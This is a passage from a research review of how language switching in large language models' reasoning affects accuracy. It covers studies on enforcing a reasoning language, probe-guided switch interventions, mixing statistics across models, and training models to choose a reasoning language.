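Zhao and colleagues conclude that enforcing the language often lowers accuracy, but part of the loss may have another cause. Qwen3-14B lost 6 points in English, even though it reasoned in English with or without enforcement. Most of its 8-point loss in French may therefore come from the supplied sentence rather than from reasoning in French. The 24-point loss in Swahili is too large to explain this way, so the model probably reasons badly in Swahili.

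The Llama model did better in Hindi and Bengali when it reasoned in those languages. But when Wang and colleagues restricted the same model to Devanagari script on Hindi puzzles, its accuracy was lower than under any other setting, and much lower than when only Latin script was allowed. The tasks differ, but the contrast fits the idea that blocking tokens itself lowers accuracy. Blocking isn't always harmful. On Chinese puzzles, accuracy was about the same with only Chinese characters allowed as with no restriction, probably because the model rarely needed anything else.

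### Can a model's internal state predict which switches help?

Li and colleagues found several kinds of switch in QwQ-32B-Preview's reasoning. Some were for precision. For example, the English word "undefined" is a single token with a clear mathematical sense, while the Chinese alternatives take two tokens each, and one can also mean "meaningless". Others introduced technical terms such as "polynomial long division", or stock phrases such as "wait a minute". Sometimes the model switched to English altogether when it was stuck, but it often still failed.

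To separate useful switches from harmful ones, the researchers changed one switch at a time. They blocked a switch the model had made, then let the model finish its answer. They also forced switches at points where English and Chinese were both probable. A switch counted as beneficial if the answer was right with it and wrong without it, and as harmful if the reverse was true. Most switches made no difference. In the training data from the Chinese exam, 260 were beneficial, 172 harmful and 1,427 neutral.

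They then trained a probe to predict the label from the model's vectors at five of its 64 layers. The probe also received the direction of the switch, whether the switch was natural, and how evenly the model's probabilities were divided between the two languages. During generation, the probe blocked switches it classed as harmful and forced ones it classed as beneficial.

This raised accuracy by 2.92 points on the Chinese exam and 1.62 points on MATH500. The researchers kept all switches from one problem in the same part of the data, so the probe was never tested on a problem it had trained on, and averaged the results over five random splits. A probe trained on the exam also raised MATH500 accuracy by 3.00 points. On the exam, the model did better reasoning only in Chinese than with its normal mixture, yet about two-thirds of the interventions favoured English, so the probe had not just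 learned to choose the stronger language.

The evidence for these gains is weaker than the evidence for the loss from blocking English. A fifth of the exam is about 24 problems, so a gain of 2.92 points is less than one extra right answer per split. Li and colleagues also scored the probe's decisions, adding a point for each helpful intervention and subtracting one for each harmful one. The average score on the exam was 0.00014, with a standard deviation of 0.0040 between splits, so the helpful and harmful interventions almost cancelled out. They report no comparison with interventions at random points, which would show how much the choice of switches mattered.

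### Which switches go with right answers?

*Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (Lin and Jurgens, 2026) studied language mixing more widely. Its first corpus has about 7,000 reasoning texts from 15 models in 18 languages. The second has 80,532 responses from three models and 120 fine-tuned versions of them. Lin and Jurgens examined how features of the mixing related to whether the answer was right, using a statistical model meant to separate the effects of these features from those of differences between models, languages and questions.

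In both collections, accurate switching was associated with right answers. Switching counted as accurate if another language model judged that the words in the other language had the appropriate meaning. Smooth, natural-sounding switching was associated with wrong answers in both collections. Dense switching, where the language changes often from one word to the next, was associated with wrong answers in the larger collection, but not significantly in the smaller one. In the larger collection, the strongest of these associations was with the main language of the reasoning. The odds of a right answer were about 54% higher when that language was English than when it was the language of the question.

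Accurate wording may be a sign of good reasoning rather than its cause, since a model that misunderstands a problem will probably also choose the wrong words. The fine-tuning experiments are more informative. Training on ordinary translation into English, with no reasoning in the examples, made switches more accurate and less dense, while training on examples of mixed-language reasoning hardly changed how the models switched. The translation training also raised accuracy by 1.70 points in the languages with the least data. But translation practice also helps a model understand the question, so better switching may account for only part of that gain.

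#### Choosing a language for each question

In *x1*, Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose a reasoning language. They first taught each model to reason in any of 30 languages, using its own translations of its reasoning. The model then attempted each training question in English and in one other language. The researchers dropped ties and trained the original model on the better attempts.

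The version of Qwen3-4B trained on mathematics improved from 76.6% to 77.7% on grade-school problems in ten languages, and the version trained on cultural questions improved from 73.7% to 78.1% on a test about food customs. Some of these gains may come from training on better answers. In grade-school mathematics, switching language helped larger models less, and their performance was also more even across the ten languages. On cultural questions, the benefit remained as models got larger. When the models could reason in a language associated with the culture, they recalled fewer facts, but a larger share of those facts were correct (53.4% compared with 47.7% for the smallest model).

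The trained models also show that a model can use the expected language in its reasoning but not in its answer. On Swahili problems, the 4-billion-parameter model reasoned in the specified language 99.6% of the time but answered in Swahili only 24.0% of the time, about as rarely as before training. Wang and colleagues had found the opposite pattern, in which models mixed languages in their reasoning but answered in a consistent language. If there is a mechanism for selecting the language, training can evidently change how it works in one part of a response without changing how it works in the other.

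### Two ways for language to affect content

If the language of the reasoning changes how often the answer is right, language and content aren't fully independent. This dependence could arise in two ways. The model might compute the next idea differently when it is writing Chinese, which would contradict the claim that selection is separable. Or the effect might come through the text, because each written word becomes input for later steps. An ambiguous word can then cause errors even if a completely separate mechanism selected its language. In the toy model, the French score never affects the choice between water and milk, but a badly chosen French word could still cause an error in the next sentence.

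Most findings fit the second explanation. Models do worse when they reason in languages they write badly, and switching helps less as their languages become more equal. The cultural results are harder to reconcile with fully shared concepts. Japanese text seems to help a model recall facts about Japan, so some knowledge must be easier to reach from one language than another. That limits how much the languages share, but it doesn't show that the same mechanism selects both the fact and the language.

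A defender of the separate-control account can also reply that mixing is mostly free variation. A selector that isn't rewarded for keeping the reasoning in one language may drift harmlessly, and the damage from blocking English may come from the blocking itself. DeepSeek's experiment supports this reply for mathematics, since a modest reward kept the language stable with little loss of performance. The reply is less convincing for languages with little training data. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) argues from earlier studies that models follow instructions about the answer's language adequately, but can't sustain a long chain of reasoning in these languages.

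To separate these readings, an experiment has to change the language of a reasoning step without changing its meaning. Zhao and colleagues came close by translating whole reasoning texts into English and giving them back to the model. They found that accuracy depended on the reasoning itself and on the languages of the question and the reasoning. But the model only had to read the text and give an answer, so the test can't show whether switching language helps while the model is reasoning. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes assigning a language to the reasoning and measuring the effect on correctness, which would also change the language of the whole text rather than of a single step.

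In a sharper test, researchers would stop a model just after it switched to English for a phrase, replace the phrase with a faithful Chinese translation, and let the model continue without restrictions. In some control runs, they would replace the phrase with an English paraphrase instead. In others, they would leave the text unchanged but block equally probable tokens unrelated to language.

| Change | If the switch itself helps | If the switch is free variation |
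|---|---|---|
| Chinese translation of the phrase | Accuracy falls | About the same as with the paraphrase |
| English paraphrase of the phrase | Little change | Little change |
| Blocking unrelated tokens | Less harm than blocking English | As much harm as blocking English |
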